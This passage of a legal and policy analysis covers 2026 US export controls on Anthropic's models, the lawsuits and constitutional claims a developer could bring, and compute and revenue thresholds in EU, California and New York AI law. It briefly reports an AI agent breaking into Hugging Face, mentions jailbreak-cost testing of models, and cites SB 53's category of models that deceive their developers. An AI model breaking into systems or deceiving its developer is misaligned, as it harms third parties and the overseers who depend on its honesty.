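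The letter went further and treated access to a running model as a release. The bureau had taken the opposite view of cloud software in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which remain on its website. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the bureau also explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that the bureau lacks this power today. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle doubts about a power an agency already has.

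The department could answer that access lets foreign companies copy a model by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation with reconstructing source code from object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Reconstruction is slow and difficult but possible, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. It is hard to see why the chance of distillation should count for more than the chance of reconstruction.

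A third theory is that some of a model's answers are exports. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item, so detailed instructions for building a controlled hacking tool might qualify. This would justify controls on those answers, but the letter named only the two models and no controlled item that their answers would help build. To defend a ban on every answer, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous ones, which the two sides disputed.

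If access to Fable 5 is an export, so is access to GPT-5.5 and every other closed American model. The department would then have the same power over every developer, with no published standard for choosing which to restrict.

### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, challenged the order in *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, filed in Washington on 23 June. The order had cut off Legion's software developers in Canada, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, and that the models were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, worried about the precedent for other developers "like OpenAI", according to Business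 Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

Anthropic did not join the case. Legion dropped it in early July, days after the department lifted the controls, according to *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026). The court therefore did not rule on whether answering a prompt is an export.

Courts usually dismiss a case once the government withdraws the order in dispute. But in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his lawsuit after officials had taken him off the No Fly List, because they had not shown that they wouldn't put him back on it. Lutnick had kept the power to reimpose the controls on Anthropic, so the company could have made a similar argument.

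An emergency ruling on the June controls would have been difficult to get in time, because they lasted only 18 days. The D.C. Circuit took four weeks to refuse Anthropic's request to suspend the Pentagon's supply chain designation. The judges weighed the military's needs against what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

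### The ordinary rule and the Bracco case

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 allows courts to set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Judges have long held that treating similar cases differently without a good reason is arbitrary. An agency can defend itself by pointing to a relevant difference, but it must have relied on that difference when it made the decision, and its lawyers can't supply a better reason later.

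*Bracco Diagnostics v. Shalala* (1997), for example, involved several companies that had developed ultrasound contrast agents, tiny gas-filled bubbles that doctors inject to make organs show up better on a scan. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was reviewing one company's product as a medical device and its competitors' products as drugs. The drug route required longer and more expensive testing. The competitors asked the court to make all the products follow the same route, without asking it to decide which route was correct.

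The judge found the products so similar that the FDA's different treatment of them was probably arbitrary. He thought the agency could have chosen either route, as long as it used the same one for all of them. He paused its work on all the products, including the one on the easier route, until it decided which route to use. The FDA then chose to regulate them all as drugs.

A developer could describe June 2026 in much the same way, with an export ban as the hard route and a request as the easy one. But the comparison is weaker than in *Bracco* for two reasons:

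- The models differed more than the contrast agents did. GPT-5.5 trailed Mythos 5 in exploitation, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a closer match, was still unreleased when officials asked for limits.
- One agency ran both routes in *Bracco*. In June the Commerce Department issued the order, while two White House offices made the request, and a rule that an agency must be consistent with itself is harder to apply to two different parts of the government.

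The D.C. Circuit later rejected the FDA's solution in *Genus Medical Technologies v. FDA* (2021), holding that the agency could not regulate a product as a drug if it met the legal definition of a device. An agency that wants to treat similar products alike still has only the powers Congress gave it. Likewise, if access to a model is not an export, the Commerce Department could not fix the inconsistency by sending the same letter to every developer.

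Anthropic probably couldn't have obtained an order restricting GPT-5.5 either. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts have generally refused to review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action.

### The exemption for export controls

A claim like the one in *Bracco* would probably fail at the start, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts export decisions from most of the APA. Under section 4821(a), reproduced in U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), the department's functions "shall not be subject to" sections 551, 553 to 559, and 701 to 706 of title 5. Sections 553 to 559 cover public comment, hearings and licences, and sections 701 to 706 cover judicial review, including courts' power to set aside arbitrary decisions. The exceptions to this exemption concern the procedure for imposing penalties.

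The list omits section 552, the Freedom of Information Act, so outsiders can still request the records behind the June order. However, the government can withhold classified material and many licensing records.

The D.C. Circuit applied the exemption in *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022). The Commerce Department had put a spinning mill in Xinjiang on its Entity List over human rights abuses against Uyghurs. The list restricts what American companies can export to the foreign parties on it. The mill could not use the APA to challenge the listing, so it asked for an emergency ruling on the ground that officials had acted *ultra vires*, or beyond their legal powers. The mill lost because the judges thought its challenge was unlikely to succeed.

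To win an *ultra vires* claim, a company has to show that officials violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute, not just that they interpreted the statute badly. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass, the desperate long throw at the end of an American football game.

Anthropic's case would have been stronger than most. The department had deviated from its own published view of remote access, and it may have skipped the process that section 4817 requires. But the meaning of "export" is debatable, and a judge could find the department's reading wrong without finding that it had violated a clear legal limit.

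Judges may be growing more willing to examine such questions. Donohue (2026), a law professor at Georgetown, argues that courts now defer less to the government on national security. She cites *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves. This trend helps less with export controls, where Congress has told courts not to apply the APA.

The exemption does not mention the Constitution, and courts assume that Congress has not barred constitutional claims unless the statute clearly does so. Anthropic would have had three main constitutional claims.

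### Equal protection for a "class of one"

Equal protection cases usually involve groups, such as people of one race or sex. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the Supreme Court confirmed that a single person can bring one. An Illinois village had refused to connect Grace Olech's home to the water supply unless she gave it rights over a 33-foot strip of her land, though it had asked other owners for only 15 feet. The Court held that she could sue as a "class of one" if the village had intentionally, and without any rational basis, treated her differently from others in a similar situation. She did not need to prove that officials disliked her.

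This claim depends more than the other constitutional claims on a comparable case that was treated differently, and some appeals courts require an extremely close match. The government also needs only a rational reason for the difference, which need not be the one officials gave at the time. Mythos 5's lead in exploitation or Amazon's warning about Fable 5 would probably be reason enough for leaving GPT-5.5 alone. For GPT-5.6, the government could say a ban was unnecessary because OpenAI agreed to wait.

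*Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008) makes class-of-one claims even harder to win. The Supreme Court ruled that public employees cannot bring them about decisions such as dismissals, because those decisions depend on individual judgement. It gave the example of a police officer who tickets only one of many speeding drivers on a busy road. That driver can't object merely because the others weren't ticketed.

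In *Engquist*, the Court distinguished Olech's case because the village had a clear standard, a 15-foot easement, against which a judge could measure its demand. In June 2026, the government had no published standard for restricting a frontier model. This made inconsistent treatment more likely and would also have made it harder to challenge. But lower courts disagree about how far *Engquist* extends beyond employment, so a judge might not apply it to export controls.

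### Retaliation for speech

The First Amendment prohibits officials from punishing a company for what it says. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California used a three-part test in the Pentagon case. The company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's action would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the action. The government can still win by proving that it would have taken the same action without the speech, but Lin stressed that proving it *could* have is not enough.

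Anthropic could easily have met the first two parts of this test. It had criticised the government publicly and was suing it, and the June order took away two of its main products. It would have struggled to prove the motive. Hegseth celebrated the order as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, according to Rozenshtein, but his department did not issue it. The order also came a day after Amazon's warning, which gives the government a plausible explanation for its timing.

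The claim would be easier in one respect than in the Pentagon dispute, because the export order stopped a company from serving its own customers rather than ending a government contract. Lin explained that courts give officials more leeway when they act as an employer or a buyer than when they regulate. In the Pentagon dispute, the D.C. Circuit majority held, in a passage that Reason reproduces, that the First Amendment did not force the military to keep a contractor it considered a security risk.

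A developer can prove retaliation without showing that a similar developer was treated better. If officials punished two developers for their criticism, they would violate the rights of both. But better treatment of a similar developer can be good evidence of motive. In *Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019), the Supreme Court allowed people to support a claim of retaliatory arrest by showing that the police normally didn't arrest others for the same conduct. Anthropic would have similar evidence if officials knew in June that an OpenAI model had the same weakness and ignored it. The officials' request to limit GPT-5.6, however, would help the government.

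### Due process

Due process concerns the procedure officials follow before they take something away. Courts weigh the interest at stake, the risk of a mistake under the procedure used, and the burden of a better procedure. In her ruling, Lin relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, a technology company that the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". Unless the government has a particular need to act urgently, it must notify a company before labelling it a security risk, show it the unclassified evidence, and let it reply at least in writing.

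Anthropic had no such chance before the June order. If it had seen Amazon's report first, it could have retested other models, including GPT-5.5, and sent officials the results before its own models went offline. The case for a hearing is strongest when a company could quickly correct a factual error, which may have been true here.

The government would have had two serious replies. First, officials believed that a product open to the public had a dangerous defect, which is a better reason for haste than the Pentagon had for labelling Anthropic or Hesai. Second, Anthropic would have had to identify a protected interest, and the Supreme Court held in 1904 that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. Anthropic also lost its American customers, but the government could say this happened because the company couldn't check its users' nationality.

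A developer can win a due process claim even if the government treated every competitor the same way. Winning may bring only a fair hearing, after which officials could reimpose the restriction.

| Claim | What the developer must show | Is a comparator necessary? | Main difficulty in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary treatment under the APA | Officials treated similar cases differently without a good reason | Yes | Congress exempted export controls |
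| *Ultra vires* | Officials violated a clear limit on their powers | No | The meaning of "export" is open to argument |
| Class of one | Intentional difference in treatment with no rational basis | Yes | The models differed, and there was no published standard |
| Retaliation | Officials acted because of the developer's speech | No, but it can help to prove motive | Amazon's warning offers another explanation |
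| Due process | Officials took away a protected interest without a fair procedure | No | The government could claim an emergency |

### The EU principle of equal treatment

EU law has a general principle of equal treatment that binds the EU's own institutions, including its legislature. They must not treat comparable situations differently, or different situations the same way, unless there is an objective justification.

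The Court of Justice applied this principle in *Arcelor* (C-127/07), which it decided in 2008. The EU had created a market in permits to emit greenhouse gases. Steelmakers had to take part, but producers of aluminium and plastics did not, so the steelmaker Arcelor and others complained of unequal treatment. The Court worked through the case in three steps:

1. It decided whether the industries were comparable by looking at the purpose of the law. All of them emitted gases that warm the climate, so they were comparable, whether or not they competed for the same customers.
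2. It found that the law put steelmakers at a disadvantage, because they had duties that the other industries escaped.
3. It asked whether the EU had objective reasons for the difference, and held that the legislature had to demonstrate them.

The EU won at the third step. The scheme was new and complicated, so legislators could start with some industries and add others later. The chemical industry had about 34,000 installations, and including them from the start would have been a heavy administrative burden. Direct emissions from producers of aluminium and similar metals were less than a tenth of the steel industry's. But the Court said that a step-by-step approach must rest on objective criteria and that legislators must review it at reasonable intervals. The EU later brought aluminium and much of the chemical industry into the scheme.

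If a court applied this test to the June events, it would probably find Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol comparable, because the purpose was to prevent cyberattacks and the two models had similar abilities. The government would then have to explain why it banned one and made a request about the other. In an American class-of-one case, however, the developer has to rule out every rational reason for the different treatment.

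The government could argue that it, too, was addressing a new problem step by step. But the EU chose whole industries by published criteria, while the Commerce Department named one company in a private letter. Officials could cite *Arcelor* to justify taking some time to extend a restriction to similar models, but the case would be less help in explaining why they never wrote down which models were similar.

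A company cannot use the EU principle to demand an unlawful benefit that a competitor received. This limit would matter to a developer in Anthropic's position. If the law required the AI Office to restrict two models and it restricted only one, the restricted model's developer could not rely on the other model's treatment to escape the restriction.

### When a company complies with a request

OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to, so there is no order for a court to cancel. The APA allows review only of "final agency action", which means a completed decision with legal consequences. If OpenAI needed no permission to release the model, as the White House maintained, the request had no legal consequences. The White House offices that made the request also may not count as agencies, since the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the President is not one.

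Judges look beyond the label officials give an action. Hegseth followed no formal procedure when he posted against Anthropic on social media, but Judge Lin treated the post as final action because it told military contractors to comply immediately. A court would therefore want to know what officials told OpenAI. If they said a refusal would bring an is-informed letter, the request would look much more like an order. But the government could then argue that it was using its export powers and that the exemption from the APA applied.

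The First Amendment can also apply to informal government pressure. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may try to persuade a private company but may not coerce it into punishing or suppressing someone's speech. Courts consider what the official said, what power the official had, and whether the company took the words as a threat. The ruling would help OpenAI only if it could show that officials were trying to suppress speech, but they appear to have been worried about hacking.

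Customers who could not use GPT-5.6 would have a different problem, which is proving that officials were to blame. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a case brought by social media users because they could not show that government pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removal of their posts. Excluded customers would find this hard to show because OpenAI also gave its own uncertainty about the model's risks as a reason for a phased release.

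Developers may not want to sue. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* notes that the June executive order cites no statute, and predicts that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system that had no statute behind it. A voluntary system avoids that risk for the government. It may also suit the largest developers, which can help write the rules and choose the "trusted partners" who get early access. Smaller companies have more reason to object but are less likely to have received a request they could challenge.

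The request to OpenAI could still become evidence in another developer's case. Lin noted that courts often let parties demand documents when they bring constitutional claims. If the government reimposed the controls and Anthropic sued for retaliation, Anthropic could ask for officials' messages to OpenAI. Those messages might show whether officials would have used the same legal force against a competitor that refused.

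## Do rules based on computing power and company size treat comparable models alike?

A rule worded the same for every developer can still treat two equally capable models differently. California's law on frontier models covers a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and most of its duties fall only on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. A model below either threshold may be just as good at cyberattack as one above it. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's, and it has no revenue test. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year were below California's computing threshold, including some of the most capable.

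### Why lawmakers count operations

Training compute is the number of additions, multiplications and similar operations that computers perform while training a model. For pretraining, the main stage, in which a language model learns to predict text, engineers estimate it as

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses on each token of text and *D* is the number of tokens. Each parameter takes about two operations when the model makes a prediction and four more when the training software corrects it. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's line. If its developer spends another 2 × 10²⁴ on later training, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ and the model is over the line.

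Lawmakers chose to measure the computing power used in training because, for years, larger models trained on more text were reliably better at most tasks. A developer also knows this figure before training starts, whereas testers can measure a model's abilities only afterwards.

The link between computing power and capability has weakened as developers get more out of each operation. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov guessed that methods new in 2026 make one operation worth about three under older methods. If so, a model that once took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train now takes 10²⁶, which is no longer above California's threshold.

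Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, can also raise capability a great deal. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives examples from Anthropic's data. Three successive Claude models, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had almost the same pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its o3 model but scored lower, 137 against 149. These examples are evidence against rules based on pretraining alone, but weaker evidence against a rule like California's, which also counts the operations spent on reinforcement learning.

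Even a complete count of training operations misses some differences. Chips run faster when they work with less precise numbers, and Nesov estimates that Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. A developer using 8-bit numbers could therefore record about four times as many operations for the same time on the same chips, and California's law counts all operations alike, whatever their precision. Training counts also exclude the computing power a model uses when it runs, although AISI's tests showed how much that matters for cyber tasks.

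### The three laws

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if its capabilities or reach are equivalent to those of models above it.

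The EU AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). If the model has systemic risk, the developer must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. These duties began in August 2025, but developers of models already released by then have until August 2027 to comply. Developers of two similar models released a few weeks apart could therefore have different deadlines.

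The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) sets two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. That figure includes affiliates' revenue, so a company can't avoid the upper tier by moving its models into a small subsidiary.

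The legislature narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns before passing it. It raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, excluded models below the compute threshold and removed a provision letting the Attorney General make adjustments by regulation, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly. The state's Department of Technology must now review the definitions every year, and its first review is due by 1 January 2027, according to the California Legislature's analysis. The department can only recommend changes, so correcting an outdated number takes another statute.

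New York's RAISE Act originally combined the 10²⁶ threshold with a $100 million training-cost threshold. The final version adopted California's definition of a covered model instead, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that they give the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules, so New York's duties may come to differ from California's even though the definitions match.

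| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue test | None | Over $500 million, for most duties | Same as California |
| Start | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Enforcer | The Commission's AI Office | State Attorney General | Department of Financial Services |

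The federal government has not overridden the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot override a state law. That would take an act of Congress or a successful lawsuit, and Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, considers a lawsuit the bigger risk. He is campaigning for stronger state rules, so he may be too confident that Congress will not intervene.

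California enacted several more AI safety laws in autumn 2026, Wiblin reports, and Governor Gavin Newsom has recommended giving the state power to shut down a model in an emergency. The legislature had not acted on that recommendation by early December.

### Whose training counts

SB 53 adds together the computing power used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and later adds 3 × 10²⁵, the modified model exceeds the law's threshold even though neither stage did so alone.

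The rule is less clear when a second company does the later training. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use". A start-up that adds 10²⁴ operations to another company's 2 × 10²⁶ model may therefore have a frontier model without being a frontier developer. Most of the law's duties apply to frontier developers, so the start-up could avoid them even if its changes made the model more dangerous.

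The EU's count is broader in one respect. A recital to the AI Act, which guides the Act's interpretation, includes synthetic data generation alongside pretraining and fine-tuning, while California's SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data. If a developer trains a small model on millions of answers from a large one, the operations that produced those answers would count under the AI Act but apparently not under SB 53.

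### Most Claude models fall below California's line

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He attributed this to better algorithms. The disclosure appeared in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a response to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining results.

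Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. He also said the figure includes reinforcement learning, backslashN reports. If so, Anthropic was counting much the same compute that SB 53 covers.

The word "most" allows exceptions, and these may be the most important models. Nesov thinks Mythos and Fable, and perhaps Opus 5.5, probably took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. This is an outsider's guess, and his earlier estimate for the Opus 4 models was too high.

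The consequences differ between the laws:

- In the EU, a Claude model between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, so Anthropic owes the full set of duties. Some smaller Claude models may be below even the EU's line.
- In California, Anthropic is a large frontier developer if it has trained or started to train even one model above 10²⁶. But the law attaches most duties to particular models. Anthropic need not publish a transparency report for a Claude model below the line, or report critical incidents that involve it, though the law encourages frontier developers to report such incidents voluntarily.
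- In New York, the same gap will open on 1 January 2027.

If Nesov is right, California's line falls between Fable 5 and the older Opus 4.8. That would make sense for long attacks, because Fable 5's underlying model did far better than Opus 4.8 on Irregular's scenarios. But the line would also separate two models that, by Anthropic's account, could both find the flaws in Amazon's report.

McCandlish argued that a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations can miss capable models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. In that incident, in July 2026, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). McCandlish also said that Anthropic doesn't know other developers' training figures, so his example is hard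 to rely on.

A lower threshold might not have helped in that case. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident has to involve death or injury, harm on a catastrophic scale, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that greatly raises the risk of catastrophe. A break-in at another company could meet none of these criteria, however much computing power went into the model. Wiblin reports that California's Attorney General is nevertheless suing OpenAI over the attack.

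Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the computing threshold to 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic, his own company, more than most, because it believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors. The presidential adviser David Sacks objected to the same figure in a bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress. He warned that it would eventually cover much smaller start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A revenue test would answer much of that objection, but it would treat equally capable models differently depending on who made them.

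### Two equally capable models

Suppose two models, Aspen and Elm, have the same scores on every relevant test and equally strong safeguards. Aspen took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train and comes from a company that has $40 million in revenue and has never trained a larger model. Elm took 2 × 10²⁶ operations and comes from a company with $10 billion in revenue. Both are on sale in Europe and California.

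| Duty | Aspen | Elm |
|---|---|---|
| EU: document the model, have a copyright policy, summarise the training content | Yes | Yes |
| EU: test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, prevent theft | Yes | Yes |
| California: publish basic facts at release, such as intended uses and restrictions | No | Yes |
| California: report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | No | Yes |
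| California: publish a risk framework, follow it and review it every year | No | Yes |
| California: publish summaries of risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part | No | Yes |
| California: send the state regular summaries of risks from the company's own use of the model | No | Yes |
| California: give staff an anonymous way to report dangers | No | Yes |

Training compute determines whether California's law covers a model, and the developer's revenue then determines which duties apply. If the small firm had trained Elm, it would have to provide the basic facts and the incident reports, but not the framework, the risk summaries or the anonymous channel. If the large company had trained Aspen, it would have no duties in California for that model, although its duties for any larger models would continue.

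The extra operations do give a regulator some reason to examine Elm more closely, because a model with seven times the training may be better at something nobody has tested. That reason weakens as the tests improve.

Revenue has less to do with danger than computing power does. A large company usually has more customers, so a fault in its model may reach more people, and it can better afford the paperwork. But someone planning an attack gets the same help from a comparable model made by a small company, and a start-up with almost no sales can raise billions from investors. The revenue test also uses the previous year's figure, so a fast-growing developer can stay out of the upper tier for most of the year in which it becomes large. California's legislators recognized part of this problem, writing in their findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and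 that the state may then need another law.

The EU gives Aspen and Elm the same duties, but the maximum fine is a heavier burden for the smaller firm. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which is more than a third of the small firm's revenue and 3% of the large one's. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so the small firm is unlikely to face the maximum for an ordinary breach.

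SB 53 handles comparisons with already available information better. A company assessing catastrophic risk may leave out information its model provides if people can already get it in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't excuse its model by pointing out that a competitor's model gives the same answers. This mostly avoids the release-order problem in the jailbreak ratings.

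### The case for fixed lines

Estimating the number of operations used to train a model costs far less than fully testing its cyber skills. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the software keeps the chips 40% busy, the total is about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. An inspector can check this figure against electricity and cloud bills.

A developer can also work out its duties before it spends money on training. Anthropic had no such chance before the June order.

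A fixed threshold also leaves officials less room to favour anyone. Under SB 53, the Attorney General can't change which models exceed 10²⁶ operations to help a friendly company or hurt a disliked one. He can still choose whom to sue, but the accused company can point to competitors with the same duties, and a court would have a written standard for comparing the companies.

A numerical threshold protects against favouritism only if somebody knows the real numbers. Developers usually keep them secret for competitive reasons, and if outsiders misjudged Claude's training compute, they could misjudge a competitor's as well. A regulator that accepts every company's own figure might apply the threshold unevenly without realising it. Legislators can also favour some companies when they choose the threshold. Raising California's revenue test from $100 million to $500 million freed every developer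 with revenue between those figures from most of the duties.

Lawmakers exempt small firms deliberately, which is reasonable where compliance is expensive and the risk is low. But the cheapest duties in California's law, publishing a page of basic facts and reporting a serious incident, would cost a firm like Aspen's developer very little, and exempting it from them leaves the state unaware of accidents.

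The EU compromises between a fixed compute line and case-by-case judgment. Models above the line are presumed to pose systemic risk, but the Commission can look at capabilities to add a model below it or exempt one above it. This can correct the line's worst mistakes, though it brings back some of the discretion that a fixed line removes. If the Commission designated one model below 10²⁵ FLOP and ignored a similar one, it would have to justify the difference under the EU principle of equal treatment.

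### Signing all, part or none of the EU code

The EU's Code of Practice has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it. Elon Musk's company, then called xAI and listed by Soares as X, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta did not sign the code.

Signing doesn't change a developer's legal duties. It changes how the developer proves that it has met them:

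| Developer | Signed | Route to compliance |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others | All three chapters | Follow the Code |
| xAI | Safety and security | Follow the Code on systemic risk; show compliance on transparency and copyright by other adequate means |
| Meta | None | Show compliance by other adequate means throughout |

A company outside the Code has to design its own measures and persuade the AI Office that they are good enough. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its measures with the Code's, and warns that the company may receive more requests for information. The AI Act also requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the Code when setting a fine. If Meta and Google released equally risky models and made the same mistake, Meta might have to answer more questions and pay a larger fine.

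The principle of treating like cases alike probably permits this. Each company chose whether to sign, and a published set of commitments gives the AI Office less to investigate. The justification fails if officials treat a missing signature as evidence of danger, because a non-signatory may have better safeguards than a signatory. A signature also proves little on its own. xAI signed the safety chapter, yet Grok 4.5 was by far the cheapest to jailbreak of the four systems FAR.AI tested.

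### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, order corrections and impose fines. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August.

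In one set of requests, the Commission asked about security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. It did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

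The second set of requests is easier to defend as equal treatment, because the Commission stated what the recipients had in common. Any company can check whether it fits the description and whether a competitor that also fits received a request. Nobody outside the Commission can do this for the safety requests, where Meta could have received far more questions than Google, or none.

These requests are an early step. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, and fines could follow. Neither Mätzler nor Mondaq reports a fine or an order to withdraw a model.

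### Delays in the EU and UK

Critics of European regulation argue that it keeps new models from European users. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 11% of the releases reached the EU later than the United States or not at all. For the UK, the figure was 7%.

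The researchers used public sources to judge the main cause in each of 68 cases. These seem to count a model twice if it was late in both places. The researchers tentatively blamed regulation in 56 cases, or 82%. Nine others had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages. Companies may find it convenient to blame regulators for a delay that had several causes, so the true share could be lower.

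Most of the regulatory cases concerned data protection, especially the use of personal data in training. The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. But the Act's duties for these models applied only during the last ten months of the data, and nobody could enforce them until after the data ended, so the finding is weak evidence about how the 10²⁵ threshold will affect releases now.

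Data protection law has no compute threshold, but it also affected the four companies unequally. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK, the highest rates of the four. One possible reason is that Meta has more personal data from its social networks to train on, though a company's own caution would produce the same pattern. The UK and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, but GovAI found greater barriers in the EU, probably because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models.

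Delays seldom affected the best model of the day. British users never waited for the model that ranked highest on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities. EU users waited once, for 71 days in 2024, when Anthropic didn't offer them Claude 3 Opus on its website, though software developers there could use it from the start. All four companies in the study are large, so the study can't show whether the same rules discourage small firms from entering Europe.

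Delays became rarer over time, and the study found none in the first five months of 2026 for models on general release. Then the US export order made Fable 5 unavailable to everyone. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than Europe's own regulation.

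## How are open-weight and foreign models treated beside closed American ones?

US officials can get a closed American model switched off by writing to its developer. They can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and they have no direct authority over developers in China. By December 2026 the government had not restricted businesses' use of Chinese open-weight models, and its August testing framework had exempted all open-weight models, regardless of where they were developed. The best Chinese models rivalled American ones in general ability but were months behind in cyberattack capability, so they were not close equivalents of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

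### Why an order cannot recall published weights

When the June order arrived, Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off within hours because customers reached it only through servers the company controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control. Anyone with a copy can run the model, train it further or remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot see what they do with it.

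US export regulations generally do not cover technology or software that its owner has published for anyone to obtain. The Commerce Department might be able to stop an American company from publishing a model, but it would have to act before publication. A Chinese company generally needs no American permission to publish a model it built in China.

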